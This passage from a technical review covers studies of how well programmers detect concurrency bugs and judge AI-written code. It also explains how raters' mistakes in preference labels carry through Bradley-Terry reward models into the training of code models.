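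Programmers also made mistakes after they knew a defect was there. Of the 57 Mozilla defects, 17 had at least one faulty patch before the final one. Of the 23 faulty patches, five introduced a new concurrency defect, 12 introduced a defect of another kind, and six only made the original defect rarer. A rarer defect is easy to mistake for a fixed one when the program already worked on most runs.

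## How well do people find concurrency errors by reading?

Very few experiments have measured how well people find concurrency errors by reading. The two most direct ones had only 15 and 28 participants, who read code with known concurrency defects. In most other studies, the participants were students who could run the program or who answered questions about something other than defects. Ma (2023), in *Introductory Research of Human Factors In Concurrent Programming*, notes that most research on concurrent programming is about productivity and little of it covers how people understand the code.

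### Judging short programs for data races

Bidlake, Aubanel and Voyer (2023), in *Parallel Program Comprehension*, showed 76 short C programs to 11 professionals and four students, who had been programming for 20 years on average. The programs used OpenMP, a set of instructions for splitting work between threads. Half the programs contained a data race, in which two threads use the same memory location in no controlled order and at least one writes to it. Participants had up to a minute to look at each program and say whether it had a race. They took 29 seconds on average and were right 81% of the time.

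A score of 81% is good for half a minute of reading, but people would have scored 50% by guessing. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it about 62% of the time. They also knew exactly what kind of defect to look for, and that any of the programs could contain it.

Races are rarer in ordinary code, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a race, and a reader correctly judges 80% of the programs with a race and 80% of those without. The reader finds 80 races but also raises 180 false alarms, so about 70% of the warnings are wrong.

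Bidlake and colleagues give separate results for 11 of the programs but no overall rates of false acceptance or false alarms. Participants accepted the five programs with a race in 18 of 75 cases (24%) and raised false alarms about the other six in 16 of 90 (18%). These 11 programs may not be typical of the full set.

The program that participants found hardest, among those with only basic OpenMP instructions, included this loop:

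```c
#pragma omp for private(j)
for (i = 1; i < n; i++) {
    for (j = 0; j < m; j++) {
        a[i][j] = a[i][j-1] * 2;
    }
}
```

The first line divides the rows of the table `a` between threads, and each entry becomes double the entry to its left. Because `j` starts at 0, the first entry in a row is calculated from `a[i][-1]`. C stores the rows one after another in memory, so this is in practice the last entry of the previous row, which another thread may be changing at the same time. The rows seem independent because all the later entries in a row depend only on that row.

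Only four of the 15 participants said there was a race, and one of them explained it correctly. Nine of those who saw no race said the loop's iterations didn't depend on each other, which would have been true if `j` had started at 1. They seem to have understood how the threads shared the work but missed an edge case in the indexing.

Three participants objected that the code reads outside the table's bounds, and they had found a real defect. The C standard doesn't allow a program to read past the end of a row, even if the memory there belongs to the same table. Bidlake and colleagues instead treat the objection as a mistake carried over from languages such as Java.

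Participants were more often right when they felt more confident, unlike the programmers who judged AI-written assertions. But years of programming experience correlated with confidence (0.61) and not with accuracy (−0.11). A reader's own doubts may therefore help identify code that needs a second look, but an experienced colleague's confidence is a poor reason to skip that second look. These correlations are rough because the study had only 15 participants, when the researchers had hoped for 60.

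The researchers also hid some of the programs and asked participants about them. In 29% of cases with a race and 4% of cases without one, participants correctly described how the data changed. Nobody could give the size or contents of the tables. One participant had stopped reading after finding a race.

This suggests that people who look for races may learn little else about the code, which would be a problem if they also have to check that it does its job. Bidlake, Aubanel and Voyer (2025), in *Investigating the Progression of the Mental Models Formed by Programmers*, report a similar shift among experienced C programmers. After learning parallel programming, they had a better grasp of how code executes but a weaker grasp of what it represents. However, Ma asked some people to look for bugs in a concurrent Java program and others to describe its purpose, and found no significant difference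 in how well the two groups answered questions about it afterwards.

### Finding where another thread can interfere

Reviewers usually have to find a bug and explain it, which is harder than answering yes or no. In *User Evaluation of Correctness Conditions*, Sadowski and Yi (2010) gave 28 people three samples of Java code, each with one concurrency bug, and asked them to identify all the bugs. About half saw extra comments marking where another thread could affect the result.

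One sample came from Java's own library. This is a shortened version of a method that adds the text in one buffer, `sb`, to the end of another:

```java
public synchronized StringBuffer append(StringBuffer sb) {
    int len = sb.length();
    /* yield; */
    // make room for len more characters
    sb.getChars(0, len, value, index);
    return this;
}
```

While the method runs, `synchronized` makes the thread hold the lock on the buffer that receives the text, but not the lock on `sb`. Another thread can therefore shorten `sb` after this one has read its length, and the method then tries to copy characters that are no longer there. Like the ticket bug, this is an atomicity violation, so a reader looking only for data races would miss it.

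| Code sample | Found the defect without the comments | Found it with the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 8 of 15 (53%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| List of integers | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Text buffer | 1 of 15 (7%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

Without the comments, participants found the defect in 17 of 44 attempts (39%). In another 21, they gave confused or wrong answers, including reports of bugs that didn't exist. With the comments, they found it in 30 of 36 attempts (83%), and only three answers were confused or wrong. The difference was significant for the second and third samples.

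The comments showed where to look but didn't say what was wrong, and most people could work out the problem from that. One participant said they hadn't been considering that `synchronized` doesn't protect an object passed to the method. But the comments are an unusually strong hint. The text buffer has only one comment, and it is exactly where the defect is.

The 39% may be too high for programmers with a basic knowledge of threads. Of the 53 people who started the survey, 21 dropped out before they reached the code, and the researchers excluded another four, some for errors on basic questions. Sadowski and Yi found no difference between people who often wrote multithreaded code and those who rarely did, but the groups had only 17 and 11 people, so they could easily have missed a difference.

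### When someone supplies the interleaving

A reader who knows where to look still has to trace what the threads do. Fleming (2009), in *Successful Strategies for Debugging Concurrent Software*, tested this step separately with 44 undergraduates who had just had two lectures on threads. They read a 56-line server program in which one thread puts incoming requests in a queue and two handler threads take them out.

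Each of four questions described a sequence of events, such as one thread stopping at a certain line while another started. Students had to say whether the code allowed that sequence and, if so, whether it led to an error. There were three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. Half the students drew a diagram of each sequence, and the others worked in their heads.

| Scenario | Switches between threads | Right, in their heads | Right, with a diagram |
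|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32% | 59% |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 64% |
| 3 | 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 2 | 32% | 41% |
| All | | 31% | 55% |

The students who worked in their heads did no better than chance, even though the task didn't require them to come up with an input or an interleaving. Diagrams helped most in the scenarios with more switches between threads, which is what we would expect if the main problem is remembering where each thread is. Four scenarios aren't enough to be sure of that pattern, and drawing may also have helped by making students go through every step. The students were also beginners, so the 31% is weak evidence about professionals.

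Fleming had earlier watched 15 graduate students repair a larger version of this server. They had a bug report and up to two and a half hours, and they could run the program. Twelve found the faulty code, but only eight could explain the defect. The same eight fixed it, but two of them introduced a new defect.

Fleming had introduced the defect by changing one word, replacing `while` with `if`. A handler that finds the queue empty waits until a request arrives. By the time it wakes up, the other handler may have taken that request, so it has to check the queue again. Programmers therefore put the wait inside a `while` loop, which repeats the check. With `if`, the handler checks only once.

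All six students who noticed that the code broke this familiar pattern explained and fixed the defect, but only two of the other nine did. Running the program was less useful. Thirteen students added lines that printed what the program was doing, but none of them captured the sequence that caused the failure. An earlier paper on the same 15 students, *A study of student strategies for the corrective maintenance of concurrent software* (Fleming, Kraemer and colleagues, 2008), reports that everyone who relied mainly on such runs for the diagnosis failed.

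Nine students described a possible interleaving in detail, but only four described the one that caused the failure. In one student's version, both handlers woke up for the same request, although the code wakes only one at a time. A reviewer who made the same kind of mistake could reject correct code because of an interleaving that can't happen. Students also put much less effort into explanations that involved several threads than into those that involved one.

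### Patterns and locks

Recognising a pattern worked well for those six students, but it can hide gaps in understanding. *Learning concurrency* (Ben-David Kolikant, 2004) followed high-school students through two months of a concurrency course. Many learned to solve problems by applying patterns, without having to work out what the locks and signals did as the program ran.

That should be enough to notice a missing `while`. It's less useful for the text buffer, where every method has the expected `synchronized` and the code looks safe.

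Students often know that code needs a lock but choose the wrong one. *A Student's View of Concurrency* (Strömbäck, Mannila and colleagues, 2019) analysed 216 exam answers in which students had to find and remove concurrency problems. Most could identify the cause of a problem from its symptoms, but only about half removed the problems. Many used different locks for the same data in different places. If one thread takes lock A before it changes the number of tickets sold, and another takes lock B, neither waits for the other, so one can still overwrite the other's change. A reviewer who checks only that every access has a lock around it would approve this code.

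Some languages are designed to prevent these mistakes. SCOOP, an extension of the language Eiffel, automatically locks shared objects while a routine is using them. Nanz, Torshizi and colleagues compared SCOOP with ordinary Java threads in *A Comparative Study of the Usability of Two Object-oriented Concurrent Programming Languages* (2010). They randomly assigned 67 undergraduates to one or the other, gave them 90 minutes with written teaching material, and then set three tasks on paper.

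The first task was to read a program of about 80 lines and write down three strings it might print. Depending on the interleaving, it could print 28 different strings of ten characters. Each answer was scored by the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn it into one of the 28, and the three scores were averaged. For example, an answer that only left out the last letter of a possible string scored 1. The SCOOP group's answers were significantly closer to possible strings.

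This shows some understanding of concurrency, but it isn't enough for a reviewer, because someone who can name three possible outputs may miss a fourth, which could be the wrong one.

In the second task, students looked for six planted errors and got one point for each correct line and another for the reason. The SCOOP group again did significantly better. But the errors were misuses of the language, such as a `synchronized` block that didn't name an object to lock, and students could find them without considering any interleavings. A compiler would catch some of them. The two groups also had different errors, so the ones in SCOOP may have been easier to see.

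The third task was to write a short program with two threads, and the groups' scores didn't differ significantly. About 11% of the Java group included nothing to make one thread wait for the other, compared with 3.5% of the SCOOP group. Bertrand Meyer, who devised SCOOP, was one of the researchers, but the students had already taken a course that taught Java threads, which should have favoured Java. The study is reasonable evidence that SCOOP is easy to learn to read, but it doesn't show how often readers of either language would find a race condition.

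### Algorithms that experts got wrong

Published algorithms give some idea of what experts miss when they have plenty of time. In January 1966, *Communications of the ACM* printed a short method by Harris Hyman for keeping two processes from using a resource at the same time. It simplified a solution that Edsger Dijkstra had published the year before. In modern notation, each process `i`, numbered 0 or 1, does this:

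```
wants[i] = true
while turn != i:
    while wants[1 - i]:
        wait
    turn = i
use the resource
wants[i] = false
```

Suppose `turn` is 0 and neither process wants the resource yet:

| What happens | `turn` |
|---|---|
| Process 1 says it wants the resource, sees that it isn't its turn, and sees that process 0 doesn't want the resource | 0 |
| Process 0 says it wants the resource, sees that it is its turn, and starts using it | 0 |
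| Process 1 sets `turn` to 1 and starts using the resource too | 1 |

The method fails because process 1 acts on an out-of-date check. That May, Donald Knuth pointed out in the same journal that the method didn't work. The method has only a few lines and two processes, and it can fail on ordinary hardware.

Errors in longer algorithms have gone undetected for years. In 2000, six researchers published Snark, a queue that lets several threads add and remove items at both ends without locks. Simon Doherty found two errors in it while trying to prove it correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. He and several of Snark's designers described the errors in 2004.

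Chord, a method for finding data spread over many computers, appeared in 2001 and became one of the best-known designs of its kind. Pamela Zave used a tool that searches a simplified model of Chord for sequences of events that break it, and reported in 2012 that no published version was correct. Chord's computers exchange messages instead of sharing memory, but its readers also had to consider the many orders in which events can happen.

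Experts can also reject code that works. In 1999 Linux developers discussed a much faster way to release a lock on Intel processors. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, insisted that systems using it would eventually crash. He changed his mind after an Intel engineer explained that the processor's ordering rules made it safe. The developers had disagreed partly about these rules, which they couldn't learn by reading the code.

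These cases don't give an error rate, because people remember them for their mistakes and nobody has counted how many concurrent algorithms published in the same years were correct. The time it took to find the errors is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many people had checked the algorithms carefully. But the cases do show that expert authors, publication and years of use aren't enough to rule out a defect. People found the errors in both Snark and Chord while using software to examine the algorithms.

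In a 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Chris Newcombe and colleagues described Amazon's use of a model checker, a program that goes through the possible orders of events in a simplified version of a design. It found that a defect in the design of the database service DynamoDB could cause data loss. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed the defect, and the shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps.

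This is better evidence about ordinary review than a mistake in a journal, because the engineers knew the system well and had strong reasons to get it right. But they chose to check some of their most complicated designs, and they don't say how many other defects the reviews had caught. A defect that needs a 35-step sequence is also very different from those Lu and colleagues collected from open-source programs, most of which needed no more than four memory accesses.

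### Races in working code

*DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes data races at Uber, where about 6,000 developers work on 100 million lines of Go code. Every day the company runs its tests with a race detector, which looks for unordered accesses to the same memory. In three years this found more than 8,000 data races, and it still finds 5 to 15 new ones a day.

One common kind comes down to a single missing character:

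```go
err := someWork()
go func() {
    if err = Task1(); err != nil { ... }
}()
if err = Task2(); err != nil { ... }
```

The word `go` starts the function in a separate goroutine, Go's lightweight version of a thread. Both tasks store their result in the same variable, `err`. If one fails, the other can overwrite the error before the program checks for it. Writing `err := Task1()` in the third line would create a separate variable and remove the race. A reviewer has to notice the missing colon and know what it changes, in code that otherwise looks like normal error handling.

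These races were already in the shared code when the detector found them, so neither the developers who wrote them nor any reviewers had stopped them. Developers make about 1,500 changes a day, so even 15 new races a day would be only one per 100 changes. We can't calculate how often reviewers miss races from these figures, because many changes have nothing to do with concurrency and nobody recorded the races that reviewers caught. Some of the new findings are also old races that appeared only when the threads ran in a different order, and some share a cause.

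Not all of these races threatened Uber's customers, either. More than half of the lines in files with concurrency features are test code, and a data race doesn't always produce a wrong result. But Behrang and colleagues say that some races have caused crashes. The detector also finds only races in code that the tests run, so it has probably missed others.

Developers have trouble with races even after a tool has found them. Uber's developers took 11 days on average to fix a race even with a detector's report naming the lines involved, though they were presumably also doing other work. Bagherzadeh and colleagues found that Stack Overflow questions about race detectors are most often about finding the root cause of what the tool reported.

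Without a tool to detect them, data races can stay in a program for a long time. *The Evolution of Data Races* examined successive versions of two open-source projects and found that many races persisted for most of the projects' history. Some variables also stopped being involved in races and then became involved again, so code that a reviewer correctly judged safe could become unsafe after a later change.

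## How well do people judge code written by AI models?

The most direct evidence comes from very short pieces of code. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, 86 programmers each judged ten assertions about small Python functions. The full set covered 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. A tendency to accept assertions explains part of the problem. But without that tendency, and with the same overall accuracy, they would still have judged only about 61% of each kind correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Neither programming experience nor familiarity with AI tools made a detectable difference.

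### An assertion that compares the wrong things

One function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns `True` if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and Murali discuss a one-statement AI-written assertion for it. Here is the same check spelled out with loops, where `ret` is the function's result:

```python
found = False
for i in numbers:
    for j in numbers:
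        if abs(i - j) < threshold and i != j:
            found = True
assert found or not ret
```

If the function returns `False`, `not ret` is true and the assertion passes. If it returns `True`, the loops have to find two numbers whose difference is below the threshold. The condition `i != j` should stop them from comparing a number with itself.

Suppose the list is [1.0, 1.0] and the threshold is 0.5. The two numbers are 0 apart, so the function correctly returns `True`. The assertion then requires a pair with `i != j`, but `i` and `j` are always both 1.0, so no pair qualifies and the assertion raises an error on a correct answer. It should have compared the entries' positions in the list, which differ even when their values are equal.

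The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns `False`, so a function that always returned `False` would pass. This makes the assertion incomplete, and participants rated completeness separately from correctness.

Only 18% of those who saw the incorrect assertion for this function rejected it, while 77% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Programmers often use `i` and `j` for positions, and `i != j` would be correct if they were positions here, so many readers probably recognised a familiar pattern and moved on. The fault appears only when the list contains a duplicate, as was also true of the assertion about common elements that nine in ten people accepted.

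The results were reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82% of people rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each percentage is based on about a dozen answers, so these figures are rough, but people clearly don't tend to accept every AI-written assertion.

### How programmers reached their verdicts

The ten programmers who thought aloud used five strategies, often several at once. They compared the assertion with the function or its description clause by clause, followed the data through it, tried an example that should pass, tried one that should fail, or went by intuition.

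Comparing an assertion's clauses with the description works well when a clause is missing. Another function had to check three conditions, including that its inputs were integers, and the incorrect assertion left out the integer check. In the main experiment, 75% of people rejected this assertion. The assertion about close numbers is harder to catch this way because it seems to have a clause for everything in the description.

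Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because people may have relied on it when an assertion was hard. The ten participants were right 78% of the time, better than in the main experiment, even though the researchers had picked three of the five functions for their lopsided results. Explaining their reasoning may have made people more careful.

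It's unclear how much of this applies to current models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. With better models, a larger share of rejections would also be false alarms, as happens with rare data races. If 95% of assertions were correct and people judged them as they did here, about nine in ten rejections would be false alarms.

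Judging an assertion also differs from judging a whole program. Participants could assume the function was correct and had to check only a line or two against it. A reviewer of a new program has much more to read and no correct version to compare it with, but can often run it.

### Reading the description instead of the code

In 31 of the 50 think-aloud judgments, people started from the English description or comment and then read the code to confirm it. They can misjudge the code this way if they see what it should do instead of what it does.

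In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one programming course. The students read a description of a function and worked out what it should return for three inputs. Then they saw code by Meta's Code Llama model and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the code was faulty, and the researchers had warned the students that it might be.

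One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. For "ab" and "ca", it should return "ac" and "ba". A faulty version reversed each word, sorted the list and then reversed each word again, so it returned "ca" and "ab".

Students worked out all three results the code was meant to return in 95 of 160 tasks (59%), but all three results it actually returned in only 52 (33%). Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the intended and actual results when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces.

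The students may have been unable to read the code. More than half mentioned Python features they didn't know, and someone who can't follow a function may well repeat the only answer they have. The experiment also included no human-written code, and people have made the same kind of mistake with the human-written function `twice`, when they assumed it did what its name suggested.

Students did much better on the correct code, but that doesn't show that they understood it, because a student could get full marks by ignoring the code and repeating the answers from the first part.

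### Do explanations help?

AI models usually explain the code they write. To test whether these explanations help people judge the code, Kaufman and Murali added AI-written comments to most of the assertions. Some comments described the assertion exactly. Others left out a requirement, added one, or did both. For example, one assertion required a result to be sorted and free of repeats, but the incomplete comment for it didn't mention repeats.

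Even exact comments made no detectable difference to accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that comments would help. Participants were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with none, but their average confidence was higher with incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

The rise in confidence is small but fairly well supported. The fall in accuracy is less certain, because it was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. Comments also slowed people down, from about 94 seconds per assertion to between 105 and 115.

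An exact comment probably helps so little because it repeats the assertion's rule in English. Someone who hasn't thought of trying [1.0, 1.0] reads the same faulty rule twice and still has no reason to try that input. A comment that gave an input and the expected result might help more, but the experiment didn't include any.

People who can't read code have to judge it by its explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals explanations of eight AI-written data analyses. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who did best earned a bonus. Even so, participants missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and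 $1,200. Participants were better at spotting faulty reasoning than at noticing omissions.

A second survey laid out the explanations in separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the problem with the price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, and the groups were small, so it's unclear whether the extra text distracted people.

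People can also accept a model's wrong answers outside programming. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT gave a wrong final answer in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. Participants said its explanations were important for judging whether an answer was reliable.

### Choosing the better of two programs

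People who provide preference labels compare two programs, which should be easier than judging a single program. If only one is correct, the reader just has to find a difference that affects correctness.

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers for each pair. Nearly all of them had over two years of programming experience. The researchers already knew which program was better from tests, measurements of the work the processor did, or a security scanner. They took the majority verdict and gave half a point when it was undecided. Removing those half points gives the following shares, rounded to whole numbers:

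| Question | Pairs | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is correct? | 660 | 76% | 19% | 6% | 84.9% |
| Which is more efficient? | 352 | 70% | 11% | 20% | 74.9% |
| Which is more secure? | 207 | 23% | 74% | 3% | 59.7% |

Developers rarely chose the vulnerable program, although the published score for security makes it look as if they often did. They rated about three quarters of the pairs as equally secure. They made more outright mistakes about efficiency, choosing the slower program in a fifth of the pairs.

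The result for correctness is much better than Kaufman and Murali's, but several things made the task easier. Developers could test the programs by hand. A human always wrote the correct program and an AI model always wrote the faulty one, so differences in style may have revealed some answers. Taking the majority answer also improves accuracy. If three developers each have a 75% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

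Some of the mistakes involved edge cases. In one pair, the programs differed only when the input was 0, and the developers couldn't tell which was correct. In another, all three developers overlooked a requirement to count only lower-case letters. No developer reported low confidence in any of the three categories.

*HiLDe* (2025), which tested a tool that shows programmers alternatives to AI-written code, also found that programmers' confidence was a poor indicator of how secure their code was. People using an ordinary AI assistant wrote less secure code than people using the tool, but were about as confident that their solutions were correct (4.5 and 4.4 on average, respectively).

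In Liu and colleagues' study, each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 minutes across the three developers who judged it. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes, and judging efficiency or security took about 9. The researchers estimated that each pair cost about $6 at California's minimum wage.

Developers may also prefer a program for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three AI models each write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA. They then asked developers to review the code and say which version they would choose if they had to work on it.

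| Model | Tests passed, out of 7 | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |

Szych and Schwerk suggest that people may prefer code that is less correct but better structured. But only ten developers took part, and their six-to-four split between the top two is very weak evidence of which one developers in general would prefer. The survey covered structure, comments and ease of use, but not whether the programs worked.

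The tests also had problems. Every program failed the same two of the seven, apparently in part because the instructions to the models were unclear. The researchers meant to use each model's best attempt, but they showed developers a Claude program that passed two tests when another of Claude's attempts had passed three. Still, the survey shows how a preference can leave out correctness. Someone choosing code to work on has good reasons to care about its structure, and their answer doesn't show whether they noticed the failures.

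### Is AI-written code harder to judge than human code?

The clearest test would be to give people human-written and AI-written programs with equally serious defects, without saying which was which. None of these experiments did that, but there is some evidence about how AI-written code differs from human-written code, how people read it, and how much of it there is.

AI-written code tends to be shorter than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions, with one function in each pair written by a human and the other by AI for the same task. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as much branching (places where the code chooses between paths). *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) also found AI-written code simpler and more repetitive. But *Investigating The Smells of LLM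 Generated Code* (2025) cites an earlier test by the same researchers in which ChatGPT's code was more complex than human code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found human and AI code about equally readable overall, though with different kinds of readability problems.

Shorter functions with fewer branches should be easier to trace, because the reader has less to remember. But programmers often use branches to handle edge cases, so code with half as many may be tidier or may lack checks it needs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* advises reviewers of AI-written code to look for missing validation and insecure defaults. A missing check is easy to overlook, so AI-written code could be harder to judge even if it is easier to follow.

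Whether AI-written code is also faulty more often than human-written code seems to depend on the setting. Cotroneo and colleagues found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in AI-written code. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which examined changes that AI coding agents submitted to software projects, found no type of security weakness significantly more common in them than in human changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes and human changes introduced bugs at generally similar rates, though such a comparison can count only bugs that somebody later found.

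People also read code differently if they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which passages had the label. Reviewers looked at the same code for longer when it had the label, up to 15 seconds (60%) longer for a complex passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which suggests they weren't reading in finer detail.

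Twelve of the 32 also said they applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check the code's style and consistency, while those who trusted AI less checked its logic. The files contained planted defects, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

Whether people wrote the code themselves seems to matter more than how the code is labelled. In a study by Oertel and colleagues, people caught 88.5% of the planted errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with an AI assistant, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took an average of 37, 60 and 109 seconds respectively to find each error. AI had also written most of the unseen code, so AI authorship alone can't explain the gap between 80% and 66.9%. People who had prompted the assistant and tested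 its code already knew something about how it worked. Someone reviewing an agent's finished change lacks that advantage, as does someone reviewing a colleague's code.

AI-written code may also be more convincing because it looks competent. Readers use style as a clue to how much thought went into code. One game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that if a person had written something strangely complex, there was probably a reason for it, but that it would look suspicious in AI-written code. Neat code from a person may likewise suggest that they were careful, while a model can write neat code whether or not it works. None of these experiments varied how polished the code looked while keeping the defects the same. The closest evidence is the incomplete comments that raised people's confidence, and the effect was small. (Whether training on human approval makes faulty code more convincing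 is a separate question.)

The evidence that people produce more code with AI is much stronger. Oertel and colleagues' participants took about 25 minutes to write a program themselves and 15 minutes with the assistant, so they could write about 1.7 times as many programs in the same time. If the share of faulty programs and the reviewers' detection rate both stayed the same, 1.7 times as many faulty programs would get through. This also assumes that reviewers spend as long on each program as before, so they would need 1.7 times as much time in total. Ten of the participants admitted that they had checked the AI-written code only superficially, and one said that once the tests passed, they left anything else for later.

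## How do reviewers' mistakes pass into a trained model?

A reviewer who accepts a faulty change usually harms only the program being changed. The same mistake made while labelling training data can affect code the model later writes for other people. The size of the effect depends mainly on whether raters' mistakes cancel out or keep favouring the same kind of program.

### Collecting preferences for code

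Some developers pay raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA that includes 8,857 pairs of answers to coding requests. The raters needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools. They were asked to consider correctness, but also whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

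The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. After this filtering, the kappa for the code pairs was 0.90, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. That is very high, partly because the filtering removed disagreements. Raters can also agree because they all missed the same mistake, such as code that fails on an empty list.

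Other preferences come from arenas, where volunteers compare the outputs of two models without knowing which model wrote which. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built one into a code editor. While a developer is typing, it shows two possible continuations. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. Because inserting the code is the vote, developers can't run it in their file before voting, and the vote stands even if the code fails an hour later. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes.

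Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, argue that judging raw code is too hard because people have to simulate it in their heads. Their arena runs the two programs being compared and shows the results next to the code. A volunteer can click through a web page or play a game, edit the code and run it again, and then vote for either program, a tie or "both bad". In one example, two programs for a photo gallery looked equally reasonable as code, but only one displayed a proper grid of pictures when it ran. The researchers collected about 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had a vote, at least two exchanges and code that someone had run.

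The cheapest way to collect human judgments is to record what users do anyway. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the makers of the code editor Cursor train its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion that fails on an edge case earns the same 0.75 as one that works.

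RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this idea, which treats a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who accepts a suggestion after tracing the code for 15 seconds is therefore counted in training as having rejected it.

### From choices to a reward

Accept and reject signals can serve as a reward directly. With pairs, developers usually train a reward model first, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

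P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two programs. The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Both arenas use the same formula to rank models, with one score per model. A reward model's task is harder because it must score programs that nobody has rated.

Wang and colleagues started from an existing language model, Llama 3.3, and added a layer that turns its reading of a request and an answer into a single number. Suppose this model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, but the rater chose A. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or 43%. Training adjusts the model to make the probability higher, which raises A's score relative to B's, and then moves on to other pairs. For a pair that many people have judged, the best-fitting difference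 in scores is

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the share who chose A. If three quarters chose A, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether A works. The reward model learns whatever features of the text help it predict the choices.

Developers then use the reward model to train the model that writes code. For each request, that model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In the method that Wang and colleagues used, each answer competes with the average of the others. If three answers score 3, 1 and −1, the first is 3 points above the average of the other two, the second is level with it, and the third is 3 points below. Training therefore encourages the first and discourages the third. (Another method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains the programming model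 on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.)

No one needs to review the new answers at this stage. If the reward model has learned to score something even slightly higher for the wrong reason, training will push the programming model towards it on every request where it affects the score.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a rater would choose A with probability P, but occasionally presses the wrong button, reversing the choice with probability e. The probability that the label favours A is then

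P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P.

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the labels favour A 68% of the time. The difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. More generally, random mistakes multiply the distance between P and one half by 1 − 2e. This weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it as long as e is below one half. When e is one half, the labels contain no information.

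*ROPO* (2024) derives the same relationship for DPO. If developers know the error rate e, they can undo its effect. With e at 0.2, they can recover the original 0.8 from 0.68 by calculating (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the error rate is known, but in practice developers have to find a suitable value by trial. They can also collect more labels. With e at 0.2, they need roughly three times as many to detect a slight preference as reliably as they could without errors.

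Reward models do seem to tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports what happened when researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones and tested the reward model on RewardBench, a general benchmark that isn't limited to code:

| Labels replaced at random | Correct on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% |
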